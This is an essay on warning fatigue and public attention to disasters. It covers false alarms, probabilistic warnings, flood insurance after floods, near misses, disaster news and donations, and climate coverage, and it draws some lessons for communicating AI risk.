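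In the town of Carnation, Washington, the siren for a nearby dam has repeatedly gone off by mistake, Nautilus reported. One resident said that hearing it again would probably still give her a rush of panic, but that she would wait to find out whether it was real. "I just don't trust it anymore", she said. Habituation is a poor explanation, because her fear had not worn off with repetition. She had stopped believing the siren, as the false-alarm effect predicts.

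It is plausible, but poorly tested, that people forgive a reasonable error more readily than a fault, which would be a reason for forecasters to explain their misses. Volcanic eruptions offer some indirect support. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that later observers judged the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean to have been justified, although the expected eruption never came. Failures to warn of eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and Ontake in Japan brought lasting criticism. But these are later judgments of how officials behaved, and they don't show whether the people who left La Soufrière would have left again.

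Some people ignore warnings for reasons other than doubt. When Lim and colleagues asked people why they had not acted, nearly twice as many cited a past experience that suggested they were safe as cited doubts about the alert's accuracy. This fits learning from uneventful experience at least as well as it fits distrust of the forecaster. Psychologists quoted in WKMG's *Hurricane fatigue* (2026) offer another explanation, that repeated threats wear people out with stress and anxiety. This is expert opinion not backed by measurements, but if it is right, fatigue would call for a different remedy than disbelief.

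### Stating the odds

For most tornado warnings, the forecaster draws an area on a map and warns only the people inside it, without giving a probability. If she instead put the chance of a tornado at 30%, a single evening without one would not prove her wrong. She would be wrong only if tornadoes followed such forecasts much more or less often than 30% of the time.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested whether this helps. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, 354 psychology students at the University of Washington played the role of a company contracted to keep a town's roads free of ice. Over a series of trials, they saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature and advice on whether to salt the roads, then chose between paying $1,000 for salt and risking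 an icy road, with prize money at stake. The researchers varied how often the advice proved to be a false alarm.

According to Lim and colleagues' summary, reducing false alarms did not significantly increase how often students followed the advice. Adding a probability worked better. This is encouraging because forecasters can add a probability to a warning much more easily than they can improve their forecasts. But the students played many rounds in quick succession and saw the outcome of each, so they could learn how reliable the probabilities were. Following advice also differs from trusting it, since a student told that the chance of ice is 40% may salt the road because the calculation favours it, whatever she thinks of the forecaster.

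*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* used a similar game and found that the better form of advice depends on what the forecaster wants people to do. Probabilities were better at getting players to take an unusual precaution, one that makes sense only if the forecast calls for it. Flat recommendations to take it did worse because their false certainty exposed them to the cry-wolf effect. But a flat recommendation was better at getting players to carry on as normal. So a forecaster who always gives probabilities may lead some people to take precautions they don't need on quiet days.

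The evidence so far on probabilistic tornado warnings is mostly about how well people understand them and how people would respond in models. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* compared the present warning map with five ways of showing the odds, and found that people understood the risk better when they were shown the odds. Ugarov (2023) estimated that the probabilistic warnings planned by the Weather Service would reduce deaths. He expected people to spend more time sheltering in total, but at a lower overall cost, because they would make better choices about when to shelter. Neither result shows that people would still trust the warnings after several years.

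### Rarer dangers

Storm forecasters have an advantage over people who warn of rarer dangers, because some storm warnings come true, often on television, and remind the public that the threat is real. A danger that has never occurred provides no such reminder. A quarter of American tornado warnings are followed by a tornado. Even the people in Lim's survey whose counties had only false alarms lived in the same region as Alabama, where tornadoes killed 252 people on a single day in 2011, so they had good reason to take warnings seriously whatever their county's record.

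Storm warnings also expire, and by the next morning everyone knows whether the tornado came. The relief and gratitude that Lim and colleagues found depend on knowing that the danger has passed. People warned about the coming decades never reach a point when they know this.

Stating probabilities also helps less with AI warnings than with weather warnings. A weather forecaster who issues a hundred warnings at 30% soon has a record that anyone can check. But suppose someone warns of a catastrophe with a 5% chance each year, and a sceptic says the chance is 1%. The probability of 20 years without a catastrophe is 36% if the annual chance is 5% (0.95^20) and 82% if it is 1%. Those 20 years would therefore favour the sceptic by only about 2.3 to 1, which is much weaker evidence than most people would take it for.

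*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* deals with a hazard somewhere between the two, since a given volcano may stay quiet for generations. It recommends presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, much like summer fire-danger ratings, because people comply least when they treat alerts as predictions that keep failing. But fires reinforce those ratings by occurring in most years, often close by. Nobody has shown that people keep paying attention to a raised danger level when it lasts for decades without visible harm.

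## How long an actual disaster holds attention and money

A disaster ends a quiet spell and shows that the people who warned of it had a point. Attention and money then rise, for anywhere from one evening of television news to about nine years of extra insurance. This matters for AI because people who expect a serious accident to change public opinion often assume the change would last.

### Flood insurance after a flood

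Insurance records are a good measure of how seriously people take a danger, because a policy costs money every year. An ordinary American home policy excludes floods, so owners decide each year whether to buy separate flood insurance. The federal government sets the price and doesn't raise it for a home that has flooded, so if more people buy insurance after a flood, they have probably changed their minds about the risk.

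Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance purchases before and after large floods, defined as those the president declared disasters. There were 643 of these floods between 1990 and 2007, and 92% of the counties he studied had at least one. He compared the number of policies per person in a flooded community with the number the year before the flood, adjusting for statewide trends. The year a flood comes is largely a matter of chance, so the remaining difference should be the flood's effect.

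Flood insurance purchases showed no trend in the years before a flood. They were up 8% in the year of the flood and 9% in the year after, then declined steadily. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. When another flood hit the same community, purchases rose and fell in the same way. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance* (2014), which covers 153 counties in Georgia over more than three decades, also found that recent floods raised purchases only temporarily.

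Nine years is much longer than a news story lasts, but the increase is small. A town with 1,000 policies would have had about 1,090 at the peak. According to *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, relatively few people in flood-prone parts of the United States choose to buy flood insurance, so most uninsured owners must have stayed uninsured even after a flood in their own town. Some had a good reason, since many towns include homes on high ground. Floods that cost more per resident than the median did not raise purchases more than cheaper ones.

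Purchases also rose in communities that were not flooded but shared a television market with ones that were. The rise was about a third as large as in the flooded communities and lasted six years. It was no smaller in places far from the flood, and no larger where the flooded county had a similar flood history. Viewers seem to have reacted to the coverage without considering how much it revealed about their own risk. They are a better guide than flood victims to how the public would react to an AI accident, which nearly everyone would learn about from the news.

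### Why the effect wears off

To explain the rise and fall, Gallagher begins with a homeowner who uses all the available records and learns from them in the standard statistical (Bayesian) way. After t years of records that contain S floods, she estimates the yearly chance of a flood as:

(S + α) / (t + α + β)

Her initial guess is α / (α + β), and the larger α and β are, the more evidence it takes to change her mind. Every year adds one to t, so a single flood matters less as the records get longer. American communities have decades of records, so a new flood should raise her estimate only slightly, and the rise should fade slowly because the flood stays in the records for good.

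Gallagher found a larger jump and a faster decline than this model predicts. He got a better fit by giving older years less weight. In the revised model, a flood k years ago counts as only δ^k of a flood, where δ is a number below 1, and the weight of quiet years shrinks at the same rate. The homeowner's estimate then depends mostly on recent years, so one new flood can change it a lot, but its effect soon fades.

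The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The homeowner initially guesses that the yearly flood risk is 10% (α = 1, β = 9). She has 50 years of records, with a flood in the final year. The figures show how many percentage points that flood adds to her estimate.

| Time since the flood | All years count equally (δ = 1) | Older years count for less (δ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Same year | 1.7 | 6.7 |
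| 5 years | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 10 years | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Flood insurance purchases can fall back in the years after a flood even if no one forgets it, because newcomers may know nothing about floods before they arrived. Gallagher put the average yearly migration rate of American counties at 5.5%. When he modeled homeowners as using only the years they had lived in the county, the model could often match the data without giving older years less weight. The direct evidence on migration is mixed. Purchases fell back faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, but counties with high and low migration did not differ significantly. Gallagher had only community totals, so he couldn't see whether the people dropping their policies had lived through the flood.

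The two explanations suggest different remedies. If newcomers are the problem, telling them about the flood could help. It would do less for residents who remember the flood but no longer consider it relevant.

If a town builds defences after a flood, its residents could sensibly drop their insurance, so a decline in coverage wouldn't necessarily mean that their attention had faded. Gallagher thinks this explains little of the decline, because most large flood-control projects were complete before 1980 and a second flood produced the same rise and fall in insurance as the first.

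Homeowners could avoid this problem by consulting the official flood maps, which use historical records to assign each property a risk zone, but they seem not to rely on the maps much. In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Gallagher (2014) contrasted floods with an earlier study of cancer cases that all occurred within three years. People's beliefs in that study fitted the standard model. He concluded that homeowners have more trouble using information from many years ago, even when a map summarises it.

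People make steadier choices when someone tells them the odds and that the odds haven't changed, as the description–experience gap would suggest. Kunreuther and Pauly (2015), in *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, did this in an online experiment on hurricane insurance, and 63% of participants behaved as standard economic rational-choice theory predicts. Wharton's *Insuring against catastrophic risks* (2023) reports that 31% of participants in a hurricane-insurance experiment switched between buying and not buying at least once in ten rounds. But ten rounds on a computer can't show the effect of forgetting over nine years.

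Gallagher suggests that multi-year or automatically renewed policies could keep insurance purchases as high as they are just after a flood. Owners would then have to act to drop their insurance rather than to keep it. He is cautious about recommending this because most owners pay 30% to 40% more than the insurance programme's own estimate of a fair price. Some who rush to buy after a flood may be overreacting.

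### Near misses

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied near misses, which they define as good outcomes that depended on chance. A hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city is a near miss for the residents, and it may also count as a false alarm if forecasters had warned that it would strike.

People often become less careful after a near miss, even though it shows that a danger is real. When Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) told people about earlier near misses, those people were less likely to buy flood insurance. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, described a hurricane threat to several groups. People who read about an earlier near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than those who read nothing about the past or those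 who read about a near miss with some obvious damage.

In *Close encounters*, Dillon explains that people's responses to a near miss depend on how they interpret it. People who see a disaster they avoided conclude that their house or town is resilient, while those who see a disaster that almost happened conclude that it is vulnerable and are more likely to prepare for the next one. A detail about the harm that nearly occurred can encourage the second interpretation. Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* summarises experiments that found the same pattern for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling, among people with varying degrees of expertise.

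The researchers regard being reassured by a near miss as a mistake, which is fair in their experiments because they define a near miss as luck. Outside an experiment, people don't know how much was luck. The owner of a house that has survived five hurricanes would be right to worry less about the sixth if the house is well built, but not if it survived by luck, and she usually can't tell which is true.

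Dillon believes that near misses mainly change how bad people expect a disaster to be, while their estimate of how likely it is stays about the same. If she is right, restating the odds won't undo the reassurance people take from a near miss, and a warning would have to describe how the last one could have ended.

*How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organisations struggle to learn from near misses because managers count them as successes. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety professionals, makes a similar point about the public, saying that until harm occurs, "near misses look to most people like false alarms". An AI incident that injures nobody could therefore reassure people, especially if news reports lead with the absence of damage. It could instead alarm them if reports explained what nearly went wrong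 and showed that no safeguard had prevented it.

### Disaster news and government relief

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people. On the same day, a student near Atlanta shot and wounded six classmates. American television covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the storm's victims received no American relief. A year earlier, a storm of similar size had struck India when there was less other news. The networks covered it, the American ambassador declared a disaster two days later, and the victims received American relief.

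Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether this pattern holds across about 5,000 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002. About 10% made the evening news and about 20% received relief from the government's disaster office. Worse disasters get more coverage and more relief, so simply comparing covered and uncovered disasters would be misleading. They therefore used the Olympic Games and the number of minutes networks give to their top three stories, which affect coverage but are unrelated to how much help the victims need.

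A disaster during the Olympics was about five percentage points less likely to make the news and six points less likely to receive relief. Other big stories had a similar effect. For a disaster that was only marginally newsworthy, coverage raised the chance of relief by roughly 70 points, although this estimate is imprecise. Coverage's average effect across all disasters is unlikely to exceed 16 points, because the largest get relief anyway and many small ones never do.

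This is strong evidence that competition from other news reduces attention. The victims' needs were the same whether or not there was a sporting event elsewhere, and audiences hadn't grown tired of the disasters, since many of them never reached an audience.

Eisensee and Strömberg report that 85% of the disasters the networks covered appeared in the news on only one day. The first story usually ran within a few days of the disaster. A disaster that had gone three weeks without coverage had little chance of getting any.

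They also looked for "disaster fatigue", in which editors lose interest because they have just covered something similar, but found the opposite. The networks were about 7% more likely to cover a disaster if they had reported one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. Perhaps the first story makes the second seem part of a trend. Three days is a very short period, though, so we can't infer from this result how editors treat the tenth famine in ten years.

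News coverage depends heavily on the kind of disaster. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a drought must kill 40,000 people for every person killed by a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. Fetzer and Garg found a similar preference in more recent news from 123 countries in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters* (2025). In the three days after an earthquake, foreign outlets ran 7.4% more articles mentioning the affected country. The rise was about 2% for wildfires and 1.3% for storms. Fetzer and Garg detected no consistent rise for floods, droughts or extreme temperatures.

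Coverage also rose substantially once a disaster had killed more than about 20 people. But the weight editors gave a death depended on distance and familiarity. Fetzer and Garg estimate that a storm that kills 100 people in Bangladesh gets about as much extra coverage in Germany as one that kills 43 in Italy. A sudden, filmable AI accident in a rich country would probably get far more attention than slow harm spread over many places, even if the slow harm were much worse.

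### Donations after the 2004 tsunami

The tsunami of December 26, 2004 left almost 230,000 people around the Indian Ocean dead or missing, and American charities raised about $1.6 billion for the survivors. *Media Coverage and Charitable Giving After the 2004 Tsunami* (Brown and Minty, 2006) compares daily online donations to eight relief agencies over the next 100 days with the minutes that three evening news programmes gave to the tsunami. Coverage peaked on December 30 and donations a day later. Both were still high in the first week of January, then fell slowly.

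Donations fell even when Brown and Minty held coverage constant. In their model, donations fell from the ninth day to the tenth by about 13.5% of an average day's donations. By the fiftieth day, the daily fall was 2.9%. They attribute the decline to donor fatigue, in which people have run out of money to give or have grown complacent about appeals.

But the model measures only the number of days since the tsunami, so it can't identify fatigue. A simpler explanation is that the most willing people gave first. According to a poll that Brown and Minty cite, 30% of American households had donated within two weeks. Many of them may have felt they had done their share, without being tired of the subject or of being asked.

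Congress allowed people to deduct tsunami donations made by January 31, 2005 from their 2004 taxes. On that day, five weeks after the tsunami, donations jumped by more than twice an average day's total, although no new disaster had occurred. Plenty of people were evidently still willing to give when they had a reason to do so that day. Some had probably been waiting for the deadline, so part of the jump may have come from gifts they would have made anyway.

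It is harder to tell how much the news itself raised donations. In the working paper, an extra minute of coverage was associated with a rise in donations of about 13% of the daily average. But an aftershock or a new death toll could increase both coverage and giving. The published version, also called *Media coverage and charitable giving after the 2004 tsunami*, addresses this by using announcements of American military casualties in Iraq, which took airtime from the tsunami but presumably gave few people a reason to change how much they gave its victims.

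With this method, an extra minute of television raised donations by about 2.5%. In the simple comparison, an extra minute or newspaper story was associated with an increase of 16.5% to 20.8%. Most of the apparent effect of coverage may therefore have come from events that both editors and donors were reacting to. However, a similar method in the working paper, applied to eight agencies instead of seven, barely reduced the estimate, so the estimated effect depends on details of the analysis.

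Comparisons between disasters are even less reliable. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What Drives Disaster Donations* (2008) reports that Americans gave $1.92 billion after the tsunami and $150 million after the earthquake in Pakistan the following year, and points to media attention as a reason for the difference. But the tsunami also killed more people, hit beaches that American tourists knew, and came at Christmas.

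### Two kinds of donor fatigue

"Donor fatigue" can mean that a donor is tired of requests or tired of a cause, and a charity would need to treat the two differently. A donor who is tired of requests still cares about the victims and would give again if charities left her alone for a few months, but for now she throws away every appeal, including those for other causes. A donor who is tired of the cause ignores even a rare appeal about it from a charity she has never heard of, but gives readily to something new.

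The tsunami data can't separate the two kinds of fatigue, because requests accumulated as the disaster aged. A charity could separate them by randomly varying how often it writes to donors and what it writes about. The jump in January suggests that neither kind of fatigue was very strong.

Charities that work on other problems worry that a disaster appeal will take money from them. In a 2022 article, the economists Kimberley Scharf, Sarah Smith and Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm found that major disaster appeals raised total giving. The appeals changed the timing of donations to other charities but did not reduce the total those charities received. A charity that looked only at the weeks when its income dipped could mistake a change in timing for a permanent loss.

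Brown and Wong, in *Does the Type of News Coverage Influence Donations to Disaster Relief*, found that when a cyclone hit Myanmar in May 2008, the same month as a large earthquake in China, donations for China appeared to compete with those for Myanmar. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier results, because someone who wants to help disaster victims in Asia could choose one appeal over the other, while her annual gift to a local hospital serves a different purpose.

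Brown and Wong also found that stories about new events strongly raised donations on the same day, while stories about institutions or individual people had no discernible effect. This is discouraging for charities that hope to keep a disaster in the public mind with profiles of survivors. It is more discouraging for charities concerned with a disaster that hasn't happened yet, because they have few events to report.

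### Relief, prevention and pandemic budgets

Politicians have an electoral reason to concentrate on the period just after a disaster. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American disaster spending with presidential election results. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

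The $15 figure depends on how well they accounted for other differences between places that received more and less money, so it is best read as a sign that spending on preparedness was much too low. The result about voters could reflect what they can see, rather than foolishness or ingratitude. A family and its neighbours know when it receives a relief cheque, but hardly anyone knows that a county has strengthened a drainage system, let alone which party paid for it. Similarly, one reason Eisensee and Strömberg suggest for relief following the news is that politicians want favourable publicity.

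The main federal grant that helps American state and local health departments prepare for emergencies such as pandemics grew out of the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001. The programme outlasted the alarm over those attacks, as Downs would have expected, but its funding fell from roughly $940 million in fiscal 2002 to $675 million in fiscal 2020, the budget year in which COVID-19 arrived. After inflation, the 2020 amount was worth about half the 2002 amount.

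COVID-19 killed over a million Americans, and Congress responded with enormous emergency spending on vaccines, tests and health departments. The regular grant rose to $735 million by fiscal 2024, but prices rose faster, so it bought about a tenth less than it had just before the pandemic. The White House asked for about $88 billion over five years in its fiscal 2023 budget to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress did not provide it.

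In May 2025 the White House went further and proposed ending the CDC's preparedness and response funding in fiscal 2026, arguing that states could do the work better. The proposal came less than two years after the government ended the official COVID-19 emergency. Congress sets the budget, so the proposal did not itself cut the funding.

These budgets may have causes other than public forgetting. Pressure to restrain spending affected many programmes in the 2010s. After 2020, many Americans also resented school closures, vaccine rules and the agencies that had recommended them. People who remember the pandemic vividly may oppose preparedness because they associate it with those measures. A disaster can therefore raise concern about a danger while lowering support for the people who work on it, an effect we would have no reason to expect from flood insurance.

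### When prevention works

Successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed. If a programme stops every outbreak before it spreads, taxpayers see years without a pandemic, just as they would if no outbreak had threatened them. They may then cut the programme because nothing has happened.

In the earlier example, 20 quiet years favoured a sceptic who put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% over someone who put it at 5%. This assumes that nobody did anything to prevent the catastrophe. Suppose the more worried person believes the chance is 5% without precautions and 1% with them. If the precautions were in place throughout, she and the sceptic both put the yearly chance at 1%, so the quiet years give no reason to prefer either view.

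The same reasoning can protect a useless programme. AIHA illustrates this with the old joke about someone who snaps their fingers to keep elephants away in a place that has no elephants. When a programme claims credit for nothing having happened, a funder cannot tell from the outcome alone whether the claim is true.

Better evidence has to come from something other than the final outcome. Researchers may be able to compare two similar regions that had different levels of protection, or find a water mark near the top of a flood wall. A health department can report the outbreaks it caught early, and an AI company can report the dangerous behaviour it found and corrected before release. Most of these reports describe near misses, however, and the experiments suggest that many readers will find them reassuring. Reporting only that the wall held may even weaken support for maintaining it. Funding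 is more likely to continue if the report also gives the height of the water and the number of homes behind the wall.

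## Climate change: news coverage and concern since the 1980s

Climate scientists spent decades warning of harm that most people could not yet see. Some of that harm has since occurred, including hotter summers and more dangerous fire seasons. Researchers have counted news stories about warming published since 1980, and Gallup has asked Americans about it since 1989. Few other warnings allow such a long comparison of news coverage and public concern.

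### Four waves of coverage

In June 1988, during a severe drought in the United States, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. In a 1999 article, Katherine McComas and James Shanahan analysed stories about warming in The New York Times and The Washington Post from 1980 to 1995. They found that coverage rose steeply at the end of the 1980s and declined in the early 1990s.

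McComas and Shanahan also found that reporters wrote more about the danger and its consequences while coverage was rising. Once coverage levelled off, reporters gave more space to disputes between scientists and to the cost of acting, and cost stayed prominent as coverage fell. This is close to the order Downs proposed, in which people are alarmed first and then realise the cost. McComas and Shanahan suggested that the changing story helped to cause the rise and fall in coverage. Causation could also run the other way, if reporters turn to costs and disputes when they run out of new dangers to describe.

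*Has the latest climate change issue-attention cycle peaked?*, by the geographer Hulme (2022), dates this first wave to 1989–1991 and lists three more in Western media. The second ran from 2006 to 2009, ending with the United Nations climate conference in Copenhagen. The third was shorter and accompanied the Paris Agreement in 2015 and 2016. The fourth, from 2019 into 2021, came with new protest movements such as Extinction Rebellion, a new round of UN scientific reports and the Glasgow conference. Hulme suspected that the fourth wave was passing when he wrote the paper, just after Sky News had moved its year-old daily climate programme out of prime time.

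The best worldwide counts come from the Media and Climate Change Observatory at the University of Colorado Boulder, which tracks news outlets in 59 countries and has figures going back to 2004. Its *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025) ranks 2021 highest for coverage, so Hulme was right about the peak. Coverage fell slowly at first, with 2022 and 2023 ranking second and third, and then faster. It was about 72% of its 2021 level in 2024 and 62% in 2025.

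Coverage kept falling in early 2026, and from January to May it was 35% below the same months of 2025, according to the Media and Climate Change Observatory's *We live in troubled times* (2026). The Observatory's *Windfall war profits* (2026) reports that a summer rebound narrowed the gap to 25% by the end of August. If the gap were 25% for the whole year, coverage in 2026 would be less than half its 2021 level.

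The summer rebound in coverage coincided with extensive visible harm. Heatwaves broke national records in Austria and South Korea, drought spread across Europe, and floods after a glacier collapse on the border of Nepal and Tibet killed more than 600 people. Yet coverage in August 2026 was 2% lower than in August 2025, when it was already low.

### Why coverage fell

Competition from other news is one obvious reason for the decline in coverage. War with Iran filled the news in early 2026, and the Media and Climate Change Observatory's *The fog of war emanating from the Trump administration* (2026) puts climate coverage that March 38% below March 2025. But the decline began years before the war, and a huge rival story doesn't necessarily push coverage this low. Newspapers published more about climate change in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, than in 2025.

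Politics explains part of the American decline. The annual UN climate conference usually brings a surge of stories, but the United States sent no delegation to the one in Brazil in November 2025. That month, five leading American newspapers published only 362 articles mentioning climate change or global warming, compared with their pandemic low of 297 in June 2020. The journalist Chris Mooney, whom the Media and Climate Change Observatory quotes on these figures, notes that worldwide coverage rose a little during the conference. He suspects a broader fatigue, due partly to the lack of progress on climate change. Downs likewise thought that discouragement could make people lose interest.

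If there is fatigue, journalists may have tired of climate change before their readers did. *Media Shied Away From Climate Coverage in 2025 Despite Increased Reader Interest* (2026) reports that news outlets avoided the subject even as readers became more interested in it. ABC, CBS and NBC cut their climate airtime by 35%, according to Covering Climate Now's *A Burning House, A Quiet Media, A Silenced Majority* (2026). The Washington Post, NPR and CBS have also cut jobs for climate journalists, which will probably reduce their climate coverage whatever their audiences want.

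The observatory's counts can be too low or too high. It searches for "climate change" and "global warming", so it misses an article about Britain's "Net Zero" target that uses neither phrase. James Painter of Oxford's Reuters Institute raises this problem in *The worrying question about climate journalism right now*, though he still believes that British coverage has dropped. The observatory also counts an article about house prices if it mentions climate change once, and *What climate journalism means heading into a 1.5 C world* (2025) attributes part of the long rise in American coverage to such mentions.

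A count of climate articles can also fall because newspapers are shrinking. *Decreasing Climate Media Coverage in the United States and Germany*, a post on the University of Hamburg blog Climate Matters, avoids this problem by measuring the share of all articles that use climate-related terms. That share has fallen in both countries and at most of the outlets studied, so shrinking newspapers can't account for the whole decline. It fell further in the United States, where it had been higher and still is.

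### Where Downs's cycle fits and where it fails

Downs's account fits the first wave well. Attention rose suddenly after dramatic events, stories about cost followed stories about danger, and coverage declined while emissions kept growing. The later waves fit less well. Downs expected interest to return occasionally after a cycle ended, but only briefly and to a minor degree. The wave that peaked in 2021 was larger than the one of 2006–2009 and set a record for coverage more than thirty years after the issue's "alarmed discovery", so climate change did not stay in the long period of low attention he predicted.

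One alternative is that attention rises in steps, with each wave leaving coverage higher than before. In a 2012 article, Diane Holt and Ralf Barkemeyer tested this idea on newspaper coverage. They found that use of the phrase "sustainable development" jumped to new levels without returning to the old ones, while coverage of climate change followed a series of cycles.

Their study ended before the two most recent waves of coverage, and the years since give some support to the idea that each low is higher than the last. Even after falling by 38%, coverage in 2025 was higher than in 12 of the 22 years on record, including every year from 2010 to 2018. But coverage may still fall as low in 2026 as it did in earlier troughs. By December 2025, monthly coverage had already dropped to levels last seen in August 2016 in Europe and February 2018 in North America.

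Institutions could explain both a rise in the minimum level of news coverage and its collapse. Downs expected the offices founded during a wave of alarm to outlast it. Climate change acquired an annual conference, a UN scientific panel with regular reports, and specialist reporters, all of which generate news in years without a disaster. The United States has since withdrawn from the panel and stopped measuring carbon dioxide at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, according to Change Research's *Americans Feel Climate Events, Split on Federal Action* (2026). Downs wrote much less about governments deliberately dismantling such institutions.

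### Steady worry and low priority

Public worry did not rise and fall with news coverage. In March 2026, Gallup found that 44% of American adults worried "a great deal" about global warming or climate change. The figure was higher only in 2017 and 2020. The table shows some of Gallup's results beside the observatory's ranking of years by coverage, where the year ranked first had the most.

| Year | News coverage worldwide, rank among 2004–2025 | Americans who worry "a great deal" | American voters who call climate change "extremely important" to their vote |
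|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Below 10th | 25% | |
| 2017 | Below 10th | 45% | |
| 2020 | 8th | 46% | |
| 2022 | 2nd | At least 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 3rd | 39% | |
| 2026 | 25% below 2025 from January to August | 44% | 29% |

Worry about climate change did not closely follow news coverage in these years. Worry was near its record in 2017, an unremarkable year for coverage, and dipped in 2023, when coverage was the third highest ever. The comparison is rough because the coverage rankings are global and annual, while Gallup interviews Americans each March. But Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs Yale University's surveys on the subject, reports the same pattern in the United States alone. In an interview reprinted in the Media and Climate Change Observatory's *It reads like satire* (2026), he says people are hearing and talking about climate change less, but there is no evidence they care less.

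Worry sometimes falls when coverage does. Both declined after the 2009 peak, and worry reached its low of 25% two years later. There was also a recession and a row over leaked emails between climate scientists during this period, so the drop in coverage may not have caused the drop in worry.

Although the average has held steady, worry has grown since 2017 among Democrats and independents and shrunk among Republicans, only 6% of whom now worry a great deal, according to UPI (2026). Supporters of both parties have lived through the same decades of warnings, so repetition alone can't explain the difference. People may judge a warning largely by which politicians repeat it.

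Few voters give climate change priority over other issues, however worried they are. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest in Gallup's October 2026 survey. According to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*, climate change ranked last of the 11 issues, with 29% of registered voters calling it extremely important. Half said the same of the economy.

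Years of shrinking coverage do not seem to explain the low rating. In October 2022, when coverage was close to its all-time peak, climate change also came last in Gallup's survey, with 26%, according to Newsmax's *Gallup Poll* (2022). The difference between 26% and 29% is within the margin of error, so the rating was about as low before coverage shrank as it was afterward.

Whether climate change ranks last depends somewhat on which issues a pollster lists. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), environment and climate policy ranked 13th of 16 issues, with 41% of registered voters calling it very important. AI was slightly ahead at 44%. Among people planning to vote for Democrats, 66% called climate policy very important, which put it fifth, behind the economy, democracy, healthcare and education. Only 15% of those planning to vote for Republicans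 said the same. Climate policy therefore ranks low among all voters partly because few Republican voters consider it very important, and partly because Democratic voters worry about more issues than Republican voters do.

People who worry about climate change may also see little point in prioritizing it. More than half of Americans consider it a very or moderately big problem, but only a quarter think the world is equipped to address it, according to a Pew survey described in Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

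### Reading the odds and sampling them

Psychologists offered a different reason why decades of warnings caused so little alarm, based on the description–experience gap. In simple gambles, people's choices can differ greatly depending on whether they read the odds or learn them from experience.

Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, reports two experiments from her earlier work with Sharoni Shafir and Ann-Renée Blais. People chose between a certain $9 and a gamble with a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of nothing, which also pays $9 on average. In one experiment, they saw a chart of these odds before choosing. In the other, each option was a deck of cards. People turned over cards for as long as they liked to learn what was in each deck, then chose one deck for a single draw that paid real money. Of those who saw the chart, 72% took the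 certain $9, compared with 24% of those who turned over cards.

Sampling makes a rare bad outcome easy to miss. Someone who turns over seven cards from the risky deck has a 48% chance of never seeing a blank (0.9^7). If she sees none, she thinks she is choosing between $9 and $10, and she takes the deck that seems to pay $10. After 20 cards the chance of having seen no blank falls to 12%, but few people draw that many. In the best-known experiment of this kind, which Ralph Hertwig and colleagues published in 2004, participants typically drew about 15 times in total across two options.

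Hertwig and colleagues also tested a choice between losses, which is closer to a decision about a warning. People could take a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is like an insurance premium and is slightly smaller than the gamble's average loss of 3.2 points. Of the people who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled.

The $9 gamble gave the largest difference of the five that Weber reports:

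| Certain amount | Gamble | Took the certain amount after sampling | Took it after seeing the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10% chance of $10 | 68% | 40% |
| $3 | 50% chance of $6 | 39% | 25% |
| $9 | 90% chance of $10 | 24% | 72% |
| $1 | 50% chance of $2 | 58% | 24% |
| $6 | 50% chance of $12 | 42% | 45% |

The first and third rows fit the theory. People who sampled gave less weight to both a rare win and a rare blank. The theory doesn't easily explain the 34-point difference in the fourth row, where neither outcome of the gamble is rare. The two columns come from separate experiments, so something else about the participants or the procedure probably contributed to that difference.

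Later experiments suggest that the gap is usually much smaller than in the $9 gamble. In 2018 Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Ralph Hertwig combined data from dozens of them, covering tens of thousands of choices. They found an average difference of about ten percentage points, and roughly twice that when one option was certain. Small samples were a major cause of the gap but did not explain all of it.

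### From gambles to global warming

Weber applied the gap between experienced and described risks to climate change. In 2006, serious and noticeable effects of warming were still rare in most places, so a typical American, even a farmer, had years of experience in which nothing alarming happened. She compared this with vaccination, where a doctor who has vaccinated thousands of children without trouble worries less about a rare seizure than a parent who has just read that it affects one child in 14,000.

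Weber did not think published warnings would alarm people, even though reading the odds of a rare event leads people to give it more weight. In her account, fear makes people take precautions, and statistics about distant harm arouse little of it. A bad personal experience arouses a great deal, and she argued that people who have just had one overreact because they give recent events the most weight. The temporary rise in flood insurance after a flood fits her argument.

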